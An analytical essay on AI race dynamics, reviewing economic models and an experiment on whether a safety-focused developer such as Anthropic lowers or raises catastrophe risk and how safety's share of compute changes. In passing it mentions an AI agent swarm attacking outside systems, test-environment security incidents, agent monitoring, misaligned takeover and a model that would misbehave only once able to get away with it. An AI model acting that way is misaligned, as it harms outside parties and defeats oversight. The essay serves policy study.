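This is an informed guess, but Karnofsky can't be neutral. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in it. His description of the rivals may also be out of date. Altman and Musk have since welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown, though a company gives up nothing by doing so.

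Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that a race between countries is inevitable. They wrote in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many frontier models were open for anyone to download. A real race would probably have changed all of this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This evidence weakens the claim that American companies must hurry because China will build the technology regardless. It is less useful for predicting what OpenAI would do if Anthropic closed, because companies in San Francisco plainly do compete.

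In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), Carlsmith accepts much of the premise but finds it uncomfortable. He argues that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger of developing it, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else might do it instead. But he points out that the clear solution, in principle, is to make sure nobody develops it until people understand how to do so safely. On this view, a company that justifies developing superintelligence by saying it is inevitable has a duty to help make it avoidable.

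### How different the careful developer is

The argument holds only if careful companies are much safer than the others, and there is reason to doubt that they are. After OpenAI's swarm of agents attacked outside systems in 2026, Amodei warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Carlsmith doesn't think any company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem, and says every company on track to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, is heading for that bet or a worse one.

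Care inside a company also does little about some of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five:

- a misaligned AI takes over;
- people use an obedient AI to seize power;
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AI first;
- a series of disruptions from AI adds up to a collapse;
- people gradually hand control to AI systems because competition pushes them to.

Better alignment directly reduces only the risk of misaligned takeover. If that were half of all the risk and a careful leader removed 60% of it, then e, the share of total risk removed, would be 30%. Governments would have to deal with much of the rest, and a race may leave them too little time to do so.

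Carlsmith's case for Anthropic depends on things a frontier company can do more easily than others. It can show that good safety practices are workable, publish demonstrations of dangerous behavior in its own models, and support regulation with some credibility. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and he feels worse when he imagines the current field without it. He also thinks a fair comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he is wary of any story in which the company does good at crippling cost to its business.

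Taking more care may also make a company less likely to lead. A forum essay, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that without regulation, only cautious companies adopt new safeguards, which slow them down and let reckless companies pull ahead. The gap would then widen because the leader attracts more investment and has better AI research tools. If so, raising e lowers q. But a larger chance of leading doesn't automatically justify a smaller safety effort. In the 25% case, a company could relax its precautions until e fell from 40% to 25%, and raise its chance of leading from 30% to 45%. Its gain would still fall from 3 points to 2.8, even before counting any extra acceleration.

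The essay admits that customers and investors might prefer safer companies, or that safety testing might become cheap. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company can get very large safety benefits while giving up little competitiveness, and that rivals will copy the measures that require giving up the least. Anthropic's rise to the front of the field fits his view better than the essay's. Still, a company might stay competitive while investing in safety because it hasn't yet tried the measures that would put it at a serious disadvantage.

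Even a leader that wanted to use its lead for safety work would have little time to do so. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The leader could do the extra work needed to make AI safe and stay in front if that work took three months, but not if it took five years.

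### Grading one's own care

A company deciding whether to join has to estimate e for itself, and it has an incentive to choose a favorable estimate. The founders of OpenAI and then of Anthropic each set out to do better than an existing company. They can't both have been right that their own company was the safest choice, although each could have improved on the company that came before.

A company that overestimates its own care, putting e at 40% when the true value is 20%, will expect to lower the risk by 3 points but will actually lower it by 1.5. If joining also adds 2 points of risk through acceleration, the company will join believing that it is helping and make things worse. This mistake is likely to be common among the companies that join, because among groups with the same real ability to reduce risk, those that overrate themselves are the most likely to start a company.

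Financial ties and colleagues' influence make the error harder to correct later. Carlsmith worries about relying on a salary from Anthropic, owning its shares, and absorbing the views of the people around him. He has tried to keep his finances such that he could comfortably leave. He also reports criticisms that people at Anthropic tend to be overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives, and he found these criticisms hard to assess from outside.

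Bias doesn't make a judgment false, though, and a rule against acting on a favorable view of one's own conduct would leave AI development to people who never question theirs. It would be better to have outsiders do the judging. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. They can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. They will find it harder to establish how much Anthropic's lead reduces the chance of catastrophe, since that depends on what its rivals would have done otherwise.

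### Safety research and frontier models

Anthropic wants to study the most capable models, and OpenAI hopes such models will do some of the safety research themselves. If that research can advance only as fast as AI does, slowing AI down gains little, so the harm from accelerating it is close to zero.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research is far less useful to a developer that can't stop. Testing whether a model is dangerous loses much of its value if nobody will hold back a model that fails. Monitoring and containment methods tend to work only up to a certain level of capability, so a developer that can't stop below that level will eventually build models too capable for them. Racing makes it harder to stop, which reduces the value of the research that frontier models were supposed to make possible.

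Amodei's view of current models also supports slowing down. He calls them "an almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In 2023, the lack of good models to study was a reason to build stronger ones. If researchers now have more material than they can use, they don't have to wait for the next model to do safety research, and developers need some other reason to keep scaling.

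Researchers can also study a frontier model without building one. They can download open models, and outside groups could negotiate access to closed ones. Anthropic's objection that customers don't get deep enough access applies only to closed models. The premise seems right in a limited form, because some research does need models close to the best available, and somebody has to build those. It doesn't follow that each company with a safety team needs its own, or that the best available model has to keep improving this quickly.

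### How rivals respond

The harm from acceleration depends largely on how competitors respond when a careful developer arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this for countries, starting from payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept. Two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does.

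They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt the winner could dominate the loser, and the payoff to each country when both race to 1, because the risks are so severe. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing against one that holds back, but it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing against one that races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, so the revised payoffs don't justify restraint by themselves.

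The case against racing depends more on their claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. They argue that a country that races convinces the other that it must race too, so the belief that a race is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what, because they think no real country is in that position. Karnofsky thinks some AI companies are in that position. Carlsmith agrees to an extent. He writes that some developers seem to intend to charge ahead whatever anyone else does, and that holding back to set an example would be wasted on them.

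Both sides could be right about different moments. A new competitor may well push the others to raise more money and release models sooner, as DeepMind's success helped bring about OpenAI. Years later, its departure might hardly slow anyone, because the money, customers and know-how would remain. So founding a company can accelerate the field much more than keeping it open does. Someone could consistently hold that Anthropic should never have started and that it shouldn't close now. Defenders who argue that little would change if Anthropic left are addressing only whether it should close.

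An existing frontier company still adds to the harm from acceleration every time it trains a stronger model or raises more money. For Anthropic in 2026, the test should be applied to each further step, which could fail even if the founding had passed.

### Closing down, pausing, or joining anyway

The most drastic alternative is for a frontier company to close and announce that its product could end the human race and that nobody knows how to make it safe. People who favor this admit that it probably wouldn't bring about an international agreement alone, but they think governments would struggle to ignore such a statement from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Closing would also weaken the excuse several companies have used, that they can't slow down because the others won't. In a gentler version, the company stops building and spends its whole budget on safety research and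 international coordination until the money runs out. Safety's share of effort would reach 100% while total scale shrank.

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* takes seriously a plan it calls "self immolation", in which a responsible leader lets rivals overtake it, puts all its resources into safety, and offers them the results. The obvious objection is that the most careful company would be leaving the frontier to the rest. Skeptics might also decide that the company was losing money and wanted a more dignified reason to drop out. The rivals might fail to use the safety work properly, but the roadmap warns that this is a convenient thing for a leading company to believe. It considers the plan quite unlikely to be politically feasible, since chief executives will push to stay ahead, but says it will quite possibly look like the obviously right choice in hindsight.

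The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants everyone to stop together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out its position in stages. AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators should then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

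Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes as if the right choices could make the risk very small, and he rarely mentions international coordination. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so a purely domestic slowdown can't be enough. If Lifland is right, a careful company with a lead of a few months can remove only a little of the risk, so the benefit of putting it in front is small. An immediate pause has a weakness too, because China could keep working while diplomats negotiated. Lifland's plan allows for this by making the pause reversible, although a country that had paused for a year might have less of a lead to bargain with.

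Carlsmith agrees with much of this but went to work at Anthropic anyway. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing such a disaster or playing an important part in it. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. One critic replied that this reads like a complete justification for turning the job down.

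His reasoning works better as a justification for one person joining a company than as a defense of the company itself. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like. He also thinks that whether Anthropic is good for the world doesn't settle whether he should work there. A new company can add competition and speed up the field. One more person designing Claude's character, the job he took, does very little of that and might make the AI safer. A safety researcher could therefore reasonably join a company that fails the break-even test. This justification applies less to a chief executive, who decides how fast the company grows.

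Carlsmith also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out on its own and turn entirely to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that the company would do this, given the commercial momentum in the other direction.

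## What models and experiments on races predict

The break-even test treated a rival's behavior as a fixed number. Economists who model races instead derive it from what each competitor wants and what it can choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing its own choice alone. These models can show what follows from fearing AI while competing to build it, though they can't show what any real chief executive will do. The relevant result from each model is whether a developer that comes to think the danger is greater responds with more safety, more speed, or both.

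### Two teams and the gap between them

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models teams racing to build AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's safety level is the chance that no disaster follows. If the winner chose 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

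Teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing to each other. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and the AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if the other team builds safe AI. A team with an enmity of 0 is therefore as happy for its rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A's capability is 0.2 higher than team B's, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so B cuts its safety and wins. If A chooses 0.4, B has to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to it than letting A win. So the most safety A can afford without losing the race is 0.4, or in general:

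leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ rival's enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With an enmity of 1, the same gap allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarizes the model as showing that it can be rational for every team to cut safety to win, even though nobody wins in a calamity.

The formula also shows the effect of fear. If both teams come to think that a disaster would be worse, and score it −1 instead of 0, losing to the rival matters half as much compared with the difference between success and disaster. This has the same effect as halving enmity, so A can choose a safety level of 0.8.

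But in this model, how careful the leader can be depends on what its rival believes. If only A becomes more frightened, B is as tempted to undercut as before, so A still can't go above 0.4 without losing the race to a less careful team. If only B becomes more frightened, A can go up to 0.8.

A bigger lead helps too. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found that a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it both win and produce a high level of safety. This is probably the best formal support for a worried leader who wants an enormous company. In the example above, though, A would need a gap of 0.5 to be perfectly safe, and the leads Amodei describes among American companies are only a few months long.

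Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. Two teams that know they are equally capable each cut safety to almost nothing. By contrast, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less. The exception is a highly decisive race, where a small advantage settles who wins. The race in *Racing to the precipice* is as decisive as possible, since the top score always wins, and this probably explains most of the disagreement.

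### A disaster that drops out of the decision

In the 2016 model, a worse disaster makes competitors more careful if they all fear it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may make no difference at all. A developer can deploy an advanced AI first or let its rival do so. Let V be the value of the AI to whoever deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and p the chance that the AI is safe. If the winner takes everything:

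1. Payoff from deploying first: p × V − (1 − p) × D − I
2. Payoff from letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − p) × D
3. Deploying first is better whenever p × V is greater than I

The catastrophe harms the developer equally in both cases, so the harm cancels out. If p is 80% and I is 8, the developer should deploy as soon as the AI is worth more than 10, whether D is 100 or 1,000.

The developer would expect to gain from deploying only if the AI were worth at least 35 when D is 100, or 260 when D is 1,000. If the AI is worth between 10 and that threshold, the developer expects a loss but still deploys first, because letting its rival go first would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

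Developers who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. Suppose a developer believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Letting the rival go first now raises the developer's expected loss by 10% of D. When D is 40, the developer will deploy once its AI is worth 5 rather than 10. When D is 80, it will deploy an AI that is worth nothing to prevent its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

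Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who reason this way. The premium is essentially the frontier argument written as an equation, without a term for the harm done by speeding up the race. Among developers who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who most fear catastrophe deploy soonest. Tan therefore expects that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race by itself and might speed it up.

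The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one developer holds back, its rival immediately deploys an AI that is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. Yet Tan also assumes that AI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it. If holding back delayed the first deployment enough to raise p from 80% to 85%, it would reduce the expected loss by 5 when D is 100 and by 50 when D is 1,000, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan accepts something close to this, which is that a developer that could verify that its rival was far from ready could ignore the race and weigh the danger in the ordinary way.

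### Danger great enough to stop a race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get the opposite result from Tan, using a model where companies can change speed at any time. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability increases.

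In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can race at speed 1 or pace itself by moving along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk. If both companies slow down together, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g) × (α − β), because it makes less progress but also loses less to its rival's progress. A company that slows down alone gives up (1 − g) × α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster.

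In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1.

| Danger of racing | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race; they can't sustain pacing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Can sustain pacing; racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle band, both companies would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the danger is 0.9 and a company with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Slowing down until the rival catches up earns the leader about 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing at once, so it races. Pacing can last if each company expects the other to match its pacing but to respond to any cheating by racing forever. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great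 that the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The two models differ on what happens when a developer holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most capable AI at the time, so a pause by the leader makes everyone safer immediately. In Tan's model, the rival takes over and the danger stays the same. Tan's assumption seems more accurate when the next company is a few weeks behind and determined to deploy, while Fudenberg and Koh's seems more accurate when that company is a year behind or willing to slow down too.

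Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can hide its internal models for six months can race for that long before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it has built. In the middle band, pacing fails once the delay is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on models before release. *Racing to the precipice* gave the opposite impression, that information is dangerous, because the teams in its model choose their safety level only once. They can use what they learn about a rival to decide how much safety to cut, but not to catch the rival breaking a promise.

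In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger can make companies slow down. The model doesn't cover safety's share of effort, because companies don't decide how much to spend on safety and the threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the forces that make developers race. In the model, three companies are going through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, with safety research getting a fixed 5%. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, and a company that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan borrows the starting scenario from the AI Futures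 Project, in which a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These are illustrative inputs rather than estimates.

The companies go faster than they would under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, for two reasons. They compete for the prize, which some company will win regardless of how fast the group goes. Each company also ignores two-thirds of the danger its speed creates, because that share falls on its rivals.

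Gan measures both forces by how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. Under a common rule, the companies would accept the delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their rewards a month later. A company that counts only a third of the danger would need three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

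| | Required benefit from a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 2.75 points | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
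| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing only the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap between the 75% risk and the 6% risk. If the companies already count all the danger they create, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. These two figures average 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44%, so the prize is no longer the larger cause.

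These percentages partly reflect how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model would produce that figure. The calculation shows that something besides impatience and shared danger must be driving companies that race that fast, but it doesn't show that a commercial prize is what drives them.

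In this model, the effect of greater fear depends on the reason for it. If AI were more dangerous at every level of capability, each month of delay would remove proportionally more danger, so companies would slow down. Gan's figures for a two-company race suggest that raising the hazard by about 65% would make three companies cut capability research from 50% of their compute to about 11%.

But AI could also be more dangerous because safety research is less productive, and then a month's delay achieves less. When Gan cuts that productivity by a quarter, the companies put 95% of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%. A leader who is frightened because alignment looks nearly impossible may therefore have less reason to slow down than one who thinks it is difficult but possible.

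Slowing down also raises safety's share of research, even if the amount of safety work stays the same. When the companies race, safety gets 5 units of compute and capability research gets 50, so safety's share is 9%. If fear leads them to cut capability research to 11 units, safety still gets 5 and its share rises to 31%. They use the compute they save to serve customers.

In Gan's model, forcing companies to put more compute into safety has a limited effect on risk, because they respond by speeding up. If every company has to put 25% of its compute into safety research, they put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which commits them to safety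 controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The companies' shift into capability research is a little artificial, since the model gives them no reward for serving customers during the takeoff, and real companies need that revenue.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, since none could then get ahead. Anthropic's habit of keeping such research private could still make sense, because the result requires every company to publish immediately and leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the findings.

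### More competitors and richer ones

A worried leader who founds a company adds a competitor. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of competitors affects risk when companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts them toward speed and raises the risk of disaster. Each company also gives safety a smaller share as more companies enter, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. Of all the models here, this one bears most directly on safety's share.

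Above a certain number of companies, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the companies themselves, yet they still race. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This resembles Tan's cancellation. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita think it helps explain why some leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. If a rule bound every company, none would need to sacrifice safety to keep up.

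The same cutoff determines whether a bigger company is safer. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk when there are few competitors, because the companies have enough to spend on safety as well as speed, but it raises the risk when there are many. A leader who says that growth funds safety could therefore be right in one market and wrong in another, even if the company honestly divided its money between safety and speed.

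Gan finds a similar effect from adding competitors. Two companies put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four put in 95% and face an 81% chance. But *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists behind the 2026 model, finds the reverse. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each one beyond the second makes them less reckless.

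The models probably disagree because a new competitor changes different things in each. In the 2026 model, companies split a fixed pool of resources, and those in a crowded field give up safety for speed. In the 2025 model, all the competitors end up equally active, so each newcomer presumably lowers everyone's chance of winning while the catastrophe stays just as bad. Gan's results also weaken if each new company adds danger of its own instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Companies may then slow down as more arrive, though total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

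The models also differ on whether one company's restraint would slow its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds a much weaker effect. If one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. When a company holds back only slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what a company keeps if it loses. Anthropic's race to the top depends partly on how rivals respond, and the models don't settle whether they would slow down or speed up.

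### What people do in a laboratory race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

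In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Their choices also earned them points.

| | Opponent plays safe | Opponent plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan for a known ending. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only the winner or tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Their chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

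The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but found no significant relationship. The stated risk did have some effect, since participants in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

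The best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe development was what the opponent had just done. In one of the main analyses, the odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often when both players had just played safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely. A simpler analysis gave weak evidence that players who were ahead took slightly more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

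The rules may explain why a 90% risk deterred so few people. Suppose a race in the most dangerous version lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses unsafe development once wins the race, faces only a 10% chance of a setback, and gets about 99 points on average.

The setback also harmed only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, so the experiment can't test Tan's argument about a shared disaster. It can't show that competition makes people reckless either, because every participant had a competitor. And people playing for a few pounds may not behave like chief executives of companies worth hundreds of billions.

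### Developers who disagree about the danger

Most of these models leave out disagreement about risk, which is their biggest omission for the question of belief. They assume that every developer knows the true risk, but real leaders disagree about it a great deal. One who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% may be competing with another who thinks it is 2%.

Some of the models suggest that one frightened competitor may not be enough to keep a race slow. In the two-team example, the leader's own fear made no difference because its rival's temptation set the limit. In Polborn's 2025 model, players may value the prize differently, but they all settle on the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts only if both companies prefer it to racing, so one that thinks the danger is slight can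 prevent it. A sufficiently frightened company would still slow down by itself for a while, but it would give up profits and part of its lead.

It is hard to tell from how a company divides its effort whether its leader fears catastrophe. A frightened leader with unworried rivals might give safety the same share as they do, because giving it more would mean losing the race. If the leader also thinks their own company is the safest, Tan's saviour premium gives them a reason to hurry.

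The other large gap in these models is total scale, because their developers mostly can't choose how big to become. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams get their capabilities by chance. Gan gives every company the same growing stock of compute, and Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same top speed. Real leaders raise money to extend their lead, and a larger lead could let them put more effort into safety, as in the subsidy result from Jensen and colleagues. But their rivals can raise money too, and if everyone grows at the same rate, no one gains the larger lead that was supposed to allow more safety.

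## How safety spending can grow while its share stays small

The race models mostly fix how big each developer is, so they can't show what happens to safety when a frightened leader raises more money. Simple arithmetic fills part of the gap. Safety amount equals safety share times total scale, and when two quantities multiply, small percentage changes in them roughly add up. Suppose leaders who are one notch more worried about catastrophe run companies with a safety share of 5.5% instead of 5%, which is 10% larger, and a total scale 20% larger. Their safety amount is about 30% larger (exactly 32%, because 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32). With logarithms the sum is exact for changes of any size:

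response of log(safety amount) to belief = response of log(safety share) + response of log(total scale)

Safety spending is total spending multiplied by safety's share, so finding that worried leaders spend more on safety doesn't show that they give it a larger share. The share could be the same if they simply run bigger companies. It could even be smaller, as long as their higher total spending more than makes up for it.

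### One developer grows tenfold

The figures in this example are invented, and all research that isn't safety work counts as capability work.

| | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total scale | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Safety share | 10% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Safety amount | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Capability work | 90 | 940 | 10.4 |
| Capability work per unit of safety work | 9 | 15.7 | 1.7 |

The sixfold increase in safety work comes entirely from the company's growth, because at its old size a 6% share would have cut safety work from 10 units to 6. If the company had kept its old share as it grew, it would now do 100 units of safety work.

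Safety's share fell without any cut to the safety team's budget. Of the 900 units the company added, 50 went to safety, or 5.6%, which brought the overall share down from 10%. People on that team would have seen their budget rise every year, and they might sincerely describe the company as more committed to safety than ever.

A decline in safety's share is especially hard to notice when a developer is growing fast. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share provides twice as much compute after six months. That developer could halve safety's share over the same period without reducing the amount of compute safety receives.

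### What pushes the share down

Most safety studies need far less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic makes this point about its own figures and warns that compute share therefore doesn't directly represent a company's total safety effort, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The capability experiments that lead up to a training run are also large and have been getting larger. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year.

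If a developer starts with 90 units of compute for capability work and 10 for safety, and only the capability compute doubles each year, safety's share drops from 10% to 5.3% after one year and 1.4% after three. Safety's share of staff might hardly change. The developer could keep safety's share of compute up by running many more safety studies, but it would need people to think of them.

Safety researchers are scarce, and compute is a poor substitute for them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. The model describes capability research, but if safety research worked the same way, six times the compute would make the same safety researchers only about 2.2 times as productive. A company that can hire capability engineers more easily than safety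 researchers will get more out of an extra chip by giving it to the engineers. AI research agents could remove this limit, but only if they are as useful for safety as for capabilities.

An AI company also needs revenue to fund its growth. In a 2026 filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool", so it can move chips between research and paying customers. Anthropic also says in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded the company's supply. Chips used for safety research could therefore be earning money instead. Serving customers doesn't by itself lower safety's share of research, since that compute isn't research. But a company with ten times the costs needs far more revenue, and customers mostly pay for capability, so it is under pressure to devote more of its research to capability.

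Leaders who fear catastrophe may still give in to this pressure. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic feels free to favor its business aggressively because it believes it is committed to safety. If he is right, the people most confident that they are careful could be the most comfortable letting safety's share of effort fall, because they see each commercial success as a success for safety.

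### What pushes it up

Stronger models need more testing and more safeguards. After security incidents in 2026 during tests of its models, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defense. It added explicit limits to the models' instructions, checks that sealed environments were in fact sealed, and monitoring that can intervene in real time. Assessment has grown too, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on a single threat, a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting.

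Some safety work grows automatically with the number of AI agents a company runs. IT之家 reported that in August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitors checked more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to a person. If monitoring grows only in proportion to the number of agents, safety's share stays the same, but it rises if each agent needs closer monitoring than agents did the year before.

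Safety's share also depends on whether monitoring counts as safety work. In the example disclosure that Dean and Larsen drew up for their pacing proposal, 64% of all compute goes to capability research, 4% to research with minimal effect on capabilities, and 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse. The safety share of research is about 6% without the classifiers and about 11% if they count as safety research.

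Customers may pay for safety when it makes a product more reliable. A bank that lets an AI agent move money wants one that follows instructions and admits its mistakes, and much alignment research has that aim. This demand rewards fixing faults that customers notice, but a model that would behave badly only once it was powerful enough to get away with it might satisfy every customer until then. Work that makes a model more reliable also usually makes it more useful, so most of it would count as capability work under Dean and Larsen's strict definition. The revenue from this work also funds more growth.

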